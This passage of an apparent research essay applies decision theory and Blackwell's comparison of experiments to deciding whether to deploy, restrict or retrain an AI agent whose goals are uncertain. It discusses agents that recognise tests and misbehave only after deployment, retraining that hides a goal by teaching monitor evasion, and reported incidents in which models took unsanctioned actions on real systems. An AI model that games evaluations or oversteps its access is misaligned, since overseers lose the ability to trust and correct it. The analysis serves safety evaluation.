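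They prove a matching result for the discount factor, which the checking example illustrates. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, checking first is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 under the original reward function, so the agent submits at once for 5. Under the shaped reward function, checking first is worth 9 + 0.8 × (−4) = 5.8, so the agent still checks.

This rules out a guarantee, but it does not make bad surprises likely. Smaller changes in dynamics require more extreme rewards to reverse the agent's behaviour, as the jump from 8 to 719 shows. A developer who thinks rewards of that size are implausible has some reason to expect good behaviour to survive small changes. However, that reason comes from the developer's prior, and no amount of data from the original environment would provide it.

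The theorem also depends on the definition of a reward function. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state, the action and the action's outcome, whereas many researchers let it depend only on the state and the action. Under the narrower definition, x and y in the permissions example would both have to be −1, which rules out the dangerous alternative. S′-redistribution is no longer possible under this definition, although some potential shaping usually is.

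The narrower definition is mostly a convenience for someone designing a task, who can add states to represent the outcomes. But using it to infer a goal means assuming that the agent does not care how its actions turn out, beyond what the recorded states capture. That assumption is hard to accept in the case the company most fears, since an agent that seeks access presumably cares whether it gets it.

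### Behaviour that depends on being tested

The permissions agent responds to a change in how users behave. A system might also respond to signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, under certain conditions, compliance in tests shows only that the system's goal is one of a group of goals that would all have led to compliance, so it does not uniquely identify the system as aligned.

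The theorem assumes that evaluators see a finite set of interactions, that the system's behaviour can depend on cues correlated with testing, and that the candidates include goals that agree wherever the evaluators look but diverge elsewhere. Given the last assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, so the important question is how probable such goals are. Santos-Grueiro shows with a small language model that ordinary training can produce behaviour that depends on such cues. This makes the assumption credible but does not establish how often it holds in systems that nobody trained to behave this way.

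Tests still eliminate every goal that would have led to a failure, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless or that compliant systems are deceptive. The remaining ambiguity affects the company's decision only if some compliant goals call for different options than others, as in the table above. The less the available cues reveal about whether the system is in a test, the less its distribution of actions can differ between testing and deployment.

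### What internals and interventions could add

Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. This is a good argument for examining a network's internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues recommend. Two goals that produce identical transcripts may still involve different computations, and evidence of that difference could shift the odds, which behavioural tests leave at 30 to 1.

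However, the extra evidence has to separate goals that call for different options, and it is hard to establish what an internal feature means. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial rule that happens to work in the tests.

Evaluators can also intervene by changing the agent's situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In the permissions example, they could have users grant 50% of requests instead of 10%. The agent that loses 1 whatever the reply would still expect −1 from asking, but the other agent would now expect 3, so the two would behave differently. Each new set of dynamics adds an equation, and two equations are enough to find x and y if the evaluators can measure the expected rewards.

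Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose such environments. Earlier work showed that watching an agent in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, at least when the reward depends only on the state and the action. The 2026 method first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain.

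In one experiment, a simulated agent moved through mazes with three goal squares of different value, and the researchers had 100 mazes to choose from. A version of the method that skipped the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100. This version often picked mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. The agent wandered at random in these, which revealed that it valued all the other squares equally. A test can therefore be informative even if the agent cannot succeed at it.

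Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on this approach. Part of the error in predicting how to act well in a new environment shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest comes from aspects of the reward function that matter in the new environment but that none of the tested environments reveals, so more demonstrations in the tested environments never reduce it. For the company, one realistic test with a bank account would therefore be more useful than a thousand more tests without one.

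Their guarantees apply to small environments and to an agent whose behavioural model the observer knows, at least approximately. They also assume the agent pursues its reward within each environment as the researchers describe it. A schemer would violate this assumption. It behaves well in tests because of what happens afterwards, so it treats the test as one step in a larger environment that includes deployment. Changing how often simulated users say yes might not affect its behaviour. Evaluators would have to change what it believes about the larger environment, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader.

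## When is evidence about goals sufficient for the decision?

Evidence is sufficient for a decision when nothing more the company could learn about the agent's goal would lower its expected loss. A test that identified the agent's verdict group would be sufficient for choosing between deploying, restricting and retraining, since it would lower the expected loss to 1.54, the same as knowing the exact goal. Real tests are noisier, and each reveals something different. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Few pairs of tests meet his condition, so a company usually has to compare tests for the particular decision it faces.

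### Tests as tables of probabilities

Statisticians call any source of evidence an experiment, and describe it by how likely each result is under each hypothesis. Suppose the company leaves an administrator's password in the coding agent's working files but doesn't permit the agent to use it. Suppose also, for illustration, that a power-seeking agent uses the password in 90% of runs, and an agent with any of the other three goals uses it by mistake in 10%.

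| Goal | Password used | Password not used |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Any other | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the agent uses the password, the probability of power-seeking rises from 2% to about 16%, and restricting is still the best option. If it does not, the probability falls to about 0.2%, and deploying becomes the best option. The test lowers the company's expected loss from 6.44 to 5.15, so it is worth about 1.29.

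Let P(x | g) be the probability of result x when the goal is g. The general formula is

value of a test = minₐ Σ p(g) L(g, a) − Σₓ minₐ Σ p(g) P(x | g) L(g, a)

The first term is the expected loss from the best option without the test. The second is the expected loss when the company can pick a different option after each result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that this value is never negative because a decision-maker can always ignore the result.

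Now suppose that the company does not read the agent's logs itself. A hurried reviewer reads them and reports the wrong result a quarter of the time:

| Log | Reviewer reports "used" | Reviewer reports "not used" |
|---|---|---|
| Password used | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Password not used | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For a power-seeking agent, the reviewer reports "used" with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. For any other agent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. The report is a garbling of the log, meaning a noisier version made from the log without looking at the truth again. In symbols, an experiment Q is a garbling of an experiment P if there is a table K of non-negative numbers, with each row adding up to 1, such that for every goal g and every result y of Q

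Q(y | g) = Σₓ P(x | g) K(x, y)

The table K must be the same for every goal. If a reviewer also knew something about the agent's training, the report could contain information that the log lacks, so it would not be a garbling of the log.

Because of the noise, restricting is the best option here whatever the reviewer reports. The test therefore has no value, and the company's expected loss stays at 6.44.

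### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem is that experiment P is at least as good as experiment Q for every prior, every menu of options and every loss table exactly when Q is a garbling of P. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea of comparing experiments across all decisions from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that a garbling is never better than the original, but proved the converse only for two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that doesn't require the number of results to be finite.

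Van Rooyen proves the easy direction in a few lines. The company can use the log to follow any rule it would have applied to the reviewer's report. It reads the log, adds random errors at the same rates as the reviewer's, and acts on the simulated report. Under every goal, it chooses each option as often as it would have with the real reviewer, so its expected loss is the same. The best way of using the log is at least as good as this one.

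The hard direction is to show that if Q is not a garbling of P, then Q is strictly better than P for some decision. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) constructs such a decision geometrically, following an earlier proof by de Oliveira. The options are the possible results of Q, so choosing one amounts to guessing what Q would have shown. Each way of using P to choose an option produces a table of how often each option comes up under each goal. Tossing a coin between two ways of using P produces the average of their tables, so the tables form a convex set, which has no dents or holes.

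Q's own table lies outside this set, because any way of using P that reproduced it would make Q a garbling of P. Since the set is closed and convex, a flat surface can separate it from Q's table, and the slope of that surface gives a number for each combination of goal and option. If these numbers are the payoffs and every goal is equally likely, someone who sees Q and picks the option named after its result will earn more on average than anyone can by using P. P is therefore not at least as good as Q for every decision.

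### Two perfect tests with no overall ranking

Suppose the company can choose between two tests that never make mistakes. Test A shows only whether the agent's goal is the style quirk, and test B shows only whether it is power-seeking. Neither test is a garbling of the other. Test A gives the same result for a power-seeking agent as for one with the intended goal, so no processing of that result can separate them. Test B likewise gives the same result for the quirk as for the intended goal.

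With test A, the company has a 30% chance of finding the quirk and deploying, which contributes 0.30 to the expected loss. Otherwise it restricts, which contributes 0.60 × 5 + 0.08 × 8 + 0.02 × 50 = 4.64. The total expected loss is 4.94, so test A is worth 1.50. Test B answers the power-seeking question discussed earlier. The expected loss with that answer is 2.50, made up of 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 from retraining a power-seeking agent and 0.30 × 1 + 0.08 × 20 = 1.90 from deploying any other agent. Test B is therefore worth 3.94.

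Test A is useful because finding the quirk rules out power-seeking, even though the company would deploy an agent with either the quirk or the intended goal. After test B, test A would add nothing, because the company would deploy a non-power-seeking agent whether or not it had the quirk. Test B is not sufficient for the decision either, because a further test for score-seeking could lower the expected loss from 2.50 to 1.54.

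Blackwell's theorem implies that there is also a decision for which test A is better. Suppose the company must decide whether to filter odd expressions out of the data for its next model. Filtering results in a loss of 2 whatever the current agent's goal is. Not filtering results in a loss of 10 if the agent has the quirk, because the next model would inherit it, and no loss otherwise.

| Decision | Expected loss with no test | With test A | With test B |
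|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, restrict or retrain | 6.44 | 4.94 | 2.50 |
| Filter the data or not | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.96 |

For the filtering decision, test A is worth 1.40 and test B only 0.04. A company that expects to face both decisions could keep both tests available. Wang studies the case where someone picks one test from a collection after learning what the decision is. The collection is at least as good as a given benchmark test for every decision exactly when the benchmark is a garbling of some lottery that draws a test from the collection and reveals which one it drew. So a set of specialised tests can be a good substitute for a general one, even if no single test in the set is.

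### Comparisons that cover fewer decisions

Blackwell's order ranks one test above another only if it is better for every decision, which leaves many pairs unranked. Renou and Venel (2023) give an example from Lehmann in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*. Two instruments measure a quantity, one with an error spread evenly between −1/3 and 1/3 and the other with an error spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. Blackwell's order does not rank them, even though the first looks plainly better.

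Narrowing the class of decisions helps. Blackwell's 1953 paper introduced weaker comparisons that cover only problems with a fixed number of options, which would be three for the company. Another approach uses the natural order in many safety decisions, where goals can be ranked from harmless to dangerous and options from permissive to cautious. A decision problem is monotone if a more cautious option that is better than a less cautious one under one goal is also better under every more dangerous goal. The deployment decision is monotone because restricting is better than deploying for score-seeking and power-seeking agents, and retraining is better than restricting only for power-seeking ones. The filtering decision is not monotone if the quirk ranks between the intended goal and score-seeking, because filtering is the best option only for the quirk.

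For monotone problems, statisticians can use the Lehmann order, which does rank the narrower measurement above the wider one. It requires the results to be ordered too, so that a higher result always makes the more dangerous goals relatively more likely. Wang shows that this can fail when an evaluator sometimes runs one test and sometimes another. For example, for three goals in rising order of danger, one test might flag 20%, 50% and 80% of agents with these goals, and the other 10%, 60% and 90%. Each test meets the requirement alone. But a flag from the second test is 0.5, 1.2 and 1.125 times as likely as a flag from the first under the three goals, a ratio that rises and then falls. Neither flag is consistently stronger evidence of danger, so the evaluator can't rank the results of both tests on a single scale.

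A company could also settle for a test P that is nearly as good as another test Q. Lucien Le Cam's deficiency measures how far P falls short of Q. It is the smallest ε for which some garbling of P gives every set of results a probability within ε of its probability under Q, whatever the system's goal. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, using P instead of Q raises the expected loss by at most ε, and Wang notes that ε is exactly the largest such increase across all decisions.

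The password test has a deficiency of 0.1 relative to test B, because treating "password used" as "power-seeking" gives the wrong answer 10% of the time under every goal. Since losses in the company's table run up to 1000, this deficiency guarantees only that using the password test instead of test B raises the expected loss by at most 100. The actual increase is 5.15 − 2.50 = 2.65. Multiplying the deficiency by the largest regret for each goal and weighting the results by the prior gives a tighter bound of 3.39. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) develops another relaxation of Blackwell's order, based on the worst-case ratio between the values of two experiments instead of the difference.

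The company may have no prior it trusts. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a decision-maker who sees the full distribution of results across a population and judges each option by its worst expected payoff among the explanations consistent with that distribution. Suppose the company has trained a large number of agents, and the hurried reviewer reports "used" for 30.8% of them. If a share q of the agents are power-seeking, then 0.30 + 0.40q = 0.308, so q is 2%. The company would have found the same share from the logs, so the reviewer's noise no longer matters.

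Rosenthal proves that experiment P is at least as good as Q for every such decision-maker exactly when Q = ΓP for some matrix Γ. Unlike a garbling, Γ may contain negative numbers, and the matrix that undoes the reviewer's errors has entries of 1.5 and −0.5. This order ranks more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's does, but it still does not rank tests A and B. However many agents the company puts through test A, it cannot learn from the results how many of those without the quirk are power-seeking.

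With a single agent, the company could try to get the same benefit by repeating the password test. That works if each run gives an independent chance of catching the agent. But if the agent leaves the password alone because it recognises the trap, it will probably recognise the trap again.

Timing also matters, because a company can revisit its decision. Renou and Venel compare a slow source, which reveals nothing in the first period and everything in the second, with a quick source, which gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 7/12 of the time in the first period and adds nothing afterwards. If the two periods count equally, the slow source is better for every decision that the company makes once per period. Someone with the slow source could imitate the quick one by tossing a coin in the first period, then choosing the true answer with probability 2/3 and the false one otherwise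 in the second. On average they would be right 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12 of the time. This result assumes that losses add up across periods. A power-seeking agent might do damage in the first period that no later decision could undo, in which case the quick source could be better.

### What the tests would show under each goal

All of these comparisons start from a known table of result probabilities. People can estimate such a table for a thermometer or a medical test from cases where they know the truth. Nobody has a collection of advanced AI systems with known, naturally arising goals, so the probabilities in an AI evaluation are largely assumptions.

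*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented case in which a company thinks a coding assistant is as likely as not to be misaligned, and deploys it only if it writes secure code in all of 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code on 1% of inputs, both in tests and in use, then passing every test lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

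Suppose instead that the assistant wants to introduce vulnerabilities after deployment and cannot tell a test from real use. Its best strategy is to write vulnerable code about once in 1,000 inputs, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. A company that sees it pass should still put the probability of misalignment at about 27%. If the assistant can always tell when it is in a test, it will pass whatever its goal is, and the probability stays at 50%. The probability after the same 1,000 clean results is therefore 0.004%, 27% or 50%, depending on an assumption that the results do not test.

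Running more tests would not necessarily help either. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that finds unmistakable signs of deployment in some real inputs but never in tests. If such signs are common enough, its best strategy is to behave well until it sees one, so it passes every test no matter how many are run.

The password test loses its value long before the agent can recognise every trap. Suppose a power-seeking agent recognises the trap in some runs and behaves like any other agent in those runs. If this happens in 9% of runs, the company no longer deploys after seeing "not used", so it restricts the agent whatever the result and the test has no value for its decision. If it happens in every run, the two rows of the table become identical. Anyone could then produce the result by drawing at random, so it is a garbling of any other experiment and cannot help distinguish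 power-seeking from the other goals in any decision.

Good evidence shows that current models can recognise tests, but it does not give the company the number it needs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models detect contexts that look like evaluations and that this measurably affects safety results, but that six ways of measuring the ability barely agree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model whether an interaction was a test does not show whether it recognised the test while answering. It also cites earlier work in which making models more or less aware of being tested shifted behaviour in different directions for different models, so an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction.

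One response is to plan for the worst table that might be true. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that this helps only if there is a limit on how wrong the assumed table can be. Without a limit, the worst case is always that the results are independent of the truth, which makes every test worthless. A company that relies on a behavioural test therefore has to defend some limit, for example by arguing that the agent has too few cues to recognise the test more than 5% of the time.

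### Goals missing from the list

The theory also requires a complete list of hypotheses, and adding one can change which test is better. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives an example with two tests and three hypotheses. The probabilities of a positive result are:

| Hypothesis | Sharper test | Blunter test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 11/15 |

For any two of these hypotheses, the blunter test is a garbling of the sharper one. With hypotheses 1 and 2, for instance, an evaluator can match the blunter test's positive rates by reporting a positive after 2/3 of the sharper test's positives and 1/3 of its negatives. Under hypothesis 3, this rule gives a positive 60% of the time, but the blunter test gives one about 73% of the time. No other rule fits hypotheses 1 and 2, so the blunter test is not a garbling when all three hypotheses are considered, and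 it must be better than the sharper test for some decision.

An evaluator who considered only two hypotheses could discard the blunter test as redundant, but that would be a mistake if a third were possible. Repeating the tests does not restore the ranking. Liu proved, with a computer-checked argument, that however many times both tests are run, the blunter test's combined results are never a garbling of the sharper test's. For any particular decision, the difference between the tests may be small after many runs, because both eventually identify the correct hypothesis.

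For AI systems, the list is unlikely to be complete. The company's four goals don't include, for example, seeking power only when the agent thinks nobody will notice. An agent with that goal would probably leave the password alone, so its row in the table would look like the row for the harmless goals.

### When the company follows a fixed rule

Finally, Blackwell's theorem assumes that the decision-maker picks the best option after each result. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies what happens when someone other than the experimenter acts on the evidence, or when the experimenter must follow a rule fixed in advance. Under such a rule, better evidence can lead to worse decisions. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that the same can happen when people interpret the results using a wrong model of how they arise.

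Suppose the company has promised to deploy the agent if the probability of power-seeking is below 1%, and to restrict it otherwise. Without a test the probability is 2%, so the company restricts the agent and expects to lose 6.44. Now it runs a slightly weaker password test, in which a power-seeking agent uses the password in 80% of runs instead of 90%. If the agent doesn't use the password, the probability falls to 0.45% and the company deploys it. The company's expected loss is 7.05, so it would have done better not to run the test.

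The 1% threshold is too high. At that probability, deploying has an expected loss of about 12 and restricting about 6, so evidence that moves the probability just below the threshold makes the company worse off. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, for rules based on the updated probabilities, more information never increases expected loss if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. The jump in expected loss at the threshold breaks this condition. Lowering the threshold to about 0.38%, where deploying and restricting have the same expected loss, would fix the rule for this loss table, but the company would have to recalculate the threshold whenever the losses or the available options changed.

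## How do the available deployment options change which goals must be told apart?

Whether two goals are verdict-equivalent depends on which deployment options are available, so a company may need to tell them apart under one set of options but not another. Adding an option can increase or reduce how much the company must know about the agent's goal.

### Three changes to the coding agent's menu

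Suppose the company cannot restrict the agent, perhaps because customers would refuse one with fewer permissions. Deploying a score-seeking agent then leads to a loss of 20 and retraining it to a loss of 15, so retraining is the better option, as it is for a power-seeking agent. The company therefore only has to find out whether the agent has either of the two harmful goals, not which one.

That question is simpler, but the answer is more valuable than before. With only its prior, the company would now retrain the agent, for an expected loss of 15.60. Knowing the goal would lower the expected loss to 2.10, a reduction of 13.50. The reduction was only 4.90 when the company could restrict the agent, because restricting it was a hedge against not knowing the goal.

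Suppose restricting is available again, along with a style filter, a program that edits odd expressions out of the agent's output. The filter's losses are 0.5 for the intended goal, because it sometimes spoils good text, 0.3 for the quirk, and 20 and 1000 for score-seeking and power-seeking, which it does nothing to stop. The filter is the best option for an agent with the quirk but not for one with the intended goal, so the company now has a reason to distinguish them. The reason is weak, because distinguishing them lowers the expected loss only from 1.54 to 1.33. If doing so adds a loss of more than 0.21, the company should not bother.

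The final example replaces the filter with closely supervised deployment, in which a person watches the agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. Its losses are 6, 7, 7 and 20, for the goals in the same order. Supervision has a lower loss than restricting a score-seeking agent (7 against 8) and retraining a power-seeking one (20 against 30), so the decision doesn't require telling these two goals apart.

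| Menu | Groups of goals | Expected loss with only the prior | Expected loss if the goal is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, restrict, retrain | {intended, quirk}, {score-seeking}, {power-seeking} | 6.44 | 1.54 |
| Without restrict | {intended, quirk}, {score-seeking, power-seeking} | 15.60 | 2.10 |
| With a style filter added | {intended}, {quirk}, {score-seeking}, {power-seeking} | 6.44 | 1.33 |
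| With close supervision added | {intended, quirk}, {score-seeking, power-seeking} | 6.44 | 1.26 |

### When a new option matters

A new option b changes the verdict for a goal g only if it beats the old best option for that goal:

L(g, b) < L(g, a*(g))

The goals for which the new option is best leave their old groups and form one new group, while every other goal stays where it was. This splits an old group if the new option is best for only some of its members, as happened with the filter. It also merges goals from different groups if the new option is best for all of them, as happened with supervision.

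Once supervision is available, restricting the agent is not the best option for any of the four goals, but it is still worth keeping as a hedge. If the company has only its prior, it should restrict the agent, because restricting has an expected loss of 6.44 and supervision has one of 6.66.

While the company is uncertain, the two merged goals still affect this choice differently. Moving one percentage point of probability from the intended goal to power-seeking makes supervision the better choice, but moving it to score-seeking instead leaves restricting better. Adding deployment options can split regret-equivalent goals, because their regrets might differ on a new option, but it can never merge goals that were not already regret-equivalent.

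### What real release decisions turned on

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which both attackers and defenders could have used. The model's goals were not the stated reason. Evidence about its goals alone would have favoured a wider release than for earlier models, since Anthropic considered it the company's best-aligned model by essentially every available measure.

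The model's goals mattered more to the earlier decision about whether to let staff use it widely. Before allowing this, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on February 24. The limited release in April made it less urgent to know how the model would treat millions of strangers, but did little to reduce the need to know how it would behave inside Anthropic, where staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's April 7 risk update. The partners' systems also mattered more than those of typical customers, because so much other software depends on them.

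In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same network weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the general release, has classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model then answers those requests. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Both configurations share any goal encoded in the weights, so Anthropic divided them by who would use the model and for what, rather than by what the model pursues.

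General release still made some questions about goals more pressing. The card adds two ways a misaligned model could do serious harm, by undermining research at other AI developers and by undermining decisions in major governments. A classifier that detects dangerous subjects may not detect subtly bad advice from a model on a permitted subject.

For Mythos 5, it matters more whether the model oversteps its instructions when given a cybersecurity task. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated network with those safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The rate for partners may differ, because their tasks and precautions are not the same as the institute's, but these figures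 are a good reason to estimate the losses for the two configurations separately.

In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a more capable model that it used internally but did not plan to release. It told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that this was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them, so the stated reason was again not about goals. Keeping Model 2 inside the company made its harmless habits and most ways outsiders could misuse it less important. But researchers were using it to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A model with a hidden goal could use such work to influence its successors, so Anthropic had more need to rule out that kind of goal than one that would only annoy customers.

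Keeping a system unreleased is therefore not necessarily safe. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines misalignment risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Testing can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

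Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In response, the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation before running them again. Like close supervision in the example, isolation reduces the damage whether the model wants to finish its task or to gain power, so the company could improve it without first determining which goal the model had.

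A developer can also delay or stage a release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That concern was about what the model could do, regardless of its goals. During a delay, the developer doesn't yet need to know how the model would treat customers, but it still needs to know how the model would treat any staff who use it.

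### Options that can be undone

Evidence that arrives after a choice is useful only if the company can still change course. Suppose that the losses from deploying and restricting the coding agent build up evenly over its period of use, and that after a tenth of this period the company learns the agent's verdict group and can switch options. Retraining has the same losses as before, whenever it starts. The expected losses are:

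- restrict permanently: 6.44
- deploy first, then switch if necessary: 3.64
- restrict first, then switch if necessary: 2.09

Deploying permanently had an expected loss of 21.9. Deploying as a trial is better than restricting permanently, although restricting first is better still. If the company can reverse its first choice, it need not distinguish all the groups before starting. It mainly has to separate goals that would do lasting damage during the trial from those that would not. It can identify score-seeking later, because a tenth of the damage from a score-seeking agent is only 2.

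If a power-seeking agent does its full damage of 1000 at once, the expected loss from deploying first rises above 21, and the option to switch is almost useless. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise argues separately about threats that the company could reverse and those that it could not.

A power-seeking agent might also behave well until the trial ends. If the trial rules out score-seeking but gives no evidence about power-seeking, the probability of power-seeking is still about 2.2%, so restricting remains the best option.

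Some deployment choices are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or change its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, changed how one of Fable 5's new safeguards behaved within two days of publishing the system card. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. If a company uses a model internally, it can shut off access, but code and training data that the model has already produced may remain in use.

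Reversing a choice also requires someone to notice that it went wrong. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. This is some evidence that such incidents were rare, but a month-long trial gives little protection if a problem takes seven months to detect.

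### Retraining when the cause is unknown

The result of retraining depends on which goal the developer is trying to change. If training penalises an agent whenever a monitor catches it misusing a password, the agent can avoid the penalty by losing interest in unauthorised access or by learning when it is being monitored. Both changes end the detected misuse, so the training score doesn't distinguish them.

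The running example gave retraining a loss of 30 for a power-seeking agent. This left out the possibility that the company retrains the agent, sees no more bad behaviour, and deploys an agent that still seeks power. If f is the probability that retraining hides the goal without removing it, the expected loss for a power-seeking agent that the company retrains and then deploys is

30 + 1000f

Restricting the original agent has a loss of 50, so retraining is better only if f is below 2%. If f is higher, restricting is the best option for both power-seeking and score-seeking, so the company would no longer need to tell the two goals apart, but only because it trusts retraining less.

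It could instead retrain the agent and then restrict it. The further loss is 5 if retraining works and 50 if it fails. The expected loss is 35 + 45f, which is lower than that of restricting the original agent if f is below one third. Keeping some protection after retraining therefore makes the choice depend much less on whether the retraining worked.

Anthropic took one precaution against this problem when it added a new monitor to its training environments. It wrote that it had modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. This addresses the right mechanism, but it does not show how often ordinary retraining hides a goal, which a company would need to know to estimate f.

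"Retrain" also covers several options. A developer might filter the training data, add new training tasks, or remove a faulty reward, as OpenAI did for the goblin habit. By the rule above, listing these remedies separately will split a group of goals if each remedy works for only some of them. A developer that has to choose a remedy cannot ignore the cause, though it may be able to if it only needs to choose between retraining and restricting.

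### Choosing a menu that avoids the hard question

If the deployment options under consideration determine which goals must be told apart, a developer might choose to consider only the options that suit it. A developer that considers only supervised deployment never has to investigate a model's goals, because its decision would be the same whatever they were.

Removing deployment options never in itself helps a company that minimises its own expected loss, because the best option on a shorter list cannot be better than the best on the full list. But the option the company chooses could still harm other people if its loss table leaves out that harm.

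An option can also seem to make it unnecessary to tell two goals apart only because its losses have been underestimated. Supervision grouped score-seeking with power-seeking because its loss for a power-seeking agent was put at 20. If the true loss were above 30, retraining would be best for that agent and the company would again need to tell the two goals apart. To avoid having to find out which of these goals the agent has, the company must find out how well supervision would work if the agent wanted power. That may be easier to test, for instance by instructing an agent to get past the supervisors.

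Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, expects developers to adjust their rules if a model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless. He warns that they will find rationalisations when they are in a hurry to release. The concern has some basis, since Anthropic's report includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither fact shows that the company changed a threshold to permit a release. Its decision on Mythos Preview is some evidence against that, because it chose a more restrictive option than its policy required.

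Outside review can expose a missing option or an underestimated loss, but only if the reviewers have enough information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR's later review of automated research used extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. A reviewer with that access could ask which options the company rejected before it drew up its list, and whether any of them would have been better if the AI had a goal that the evidence had not ruled out.

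## How do stakes and the system's access to tools set the detail required?

The more harm an AI system could do, the surer its developer has to be about its goals before deploying it. The developer can look for better evidence, or limit the system's access to tools so that a mistake about its goals would do less damage. If a system could do no serious harm whatever its goals, its developer could deploy it without investigating them.

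### Thresholds for the coding agent

Suppose again that the company has ruled out the style quirk and score-seeking, and let q be the probability of power-seeking.

If the agent has the intended goal, deploying it instead of restricting it avoids a loss of 5. If it is power-seeking, deploying it adds a loss of 1000 − 50 = 950. Deploying is therefore better than restricting as long as

5 × (1 − q) > 950 × q

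Deploying the agent is better than restricting it when the odds of power-seeking are below 5 to 950, a probability of about 0.52%. Compared with retraining, restricting avoids a loss of 10 if the agent has the intended goal but adds a loss of 20 if it is power-seeking, so restricting is better when the odds are below 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The company should deploy the agent if q, the probability that it is power-seeking, is below 0.52%, restrict it if q is between 0.52% and 33%, and retrain it if q is higher.

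These thresholds determine how precisely the company needs to know q. If its estimates range from 5% to 25%, it can restrict the agent without resolving the disagreement. If they range from 0.1% to 1%, it does not yet know whether to deploy.

Let H be the loss from deploying a power-seeking agent, which has been 1000 so far. If the other losses stay the same, the thresholds change with H as follows:

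| H | Deploy if q is | Restrict if q is | Retrain if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | below 0.0005% | 0.0005% to 33% | above 33% |
| 1000 | below 0.52% | 0.52% to 33% | above 33% |
| 100 | below 9.1% | 9.1% to 33% | above 33% |
| 40 | below 60% | never | above 60% |
| 30 or less | any value | never | never |

The first threshold also roughly shows how unlikely a goal must be before the company can leave it off its list. A harmful goal with a probability of 1% does not affect the choice by itself when H is 100, but it does when H is 1000.

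### Higher stakes call for stronger evidence

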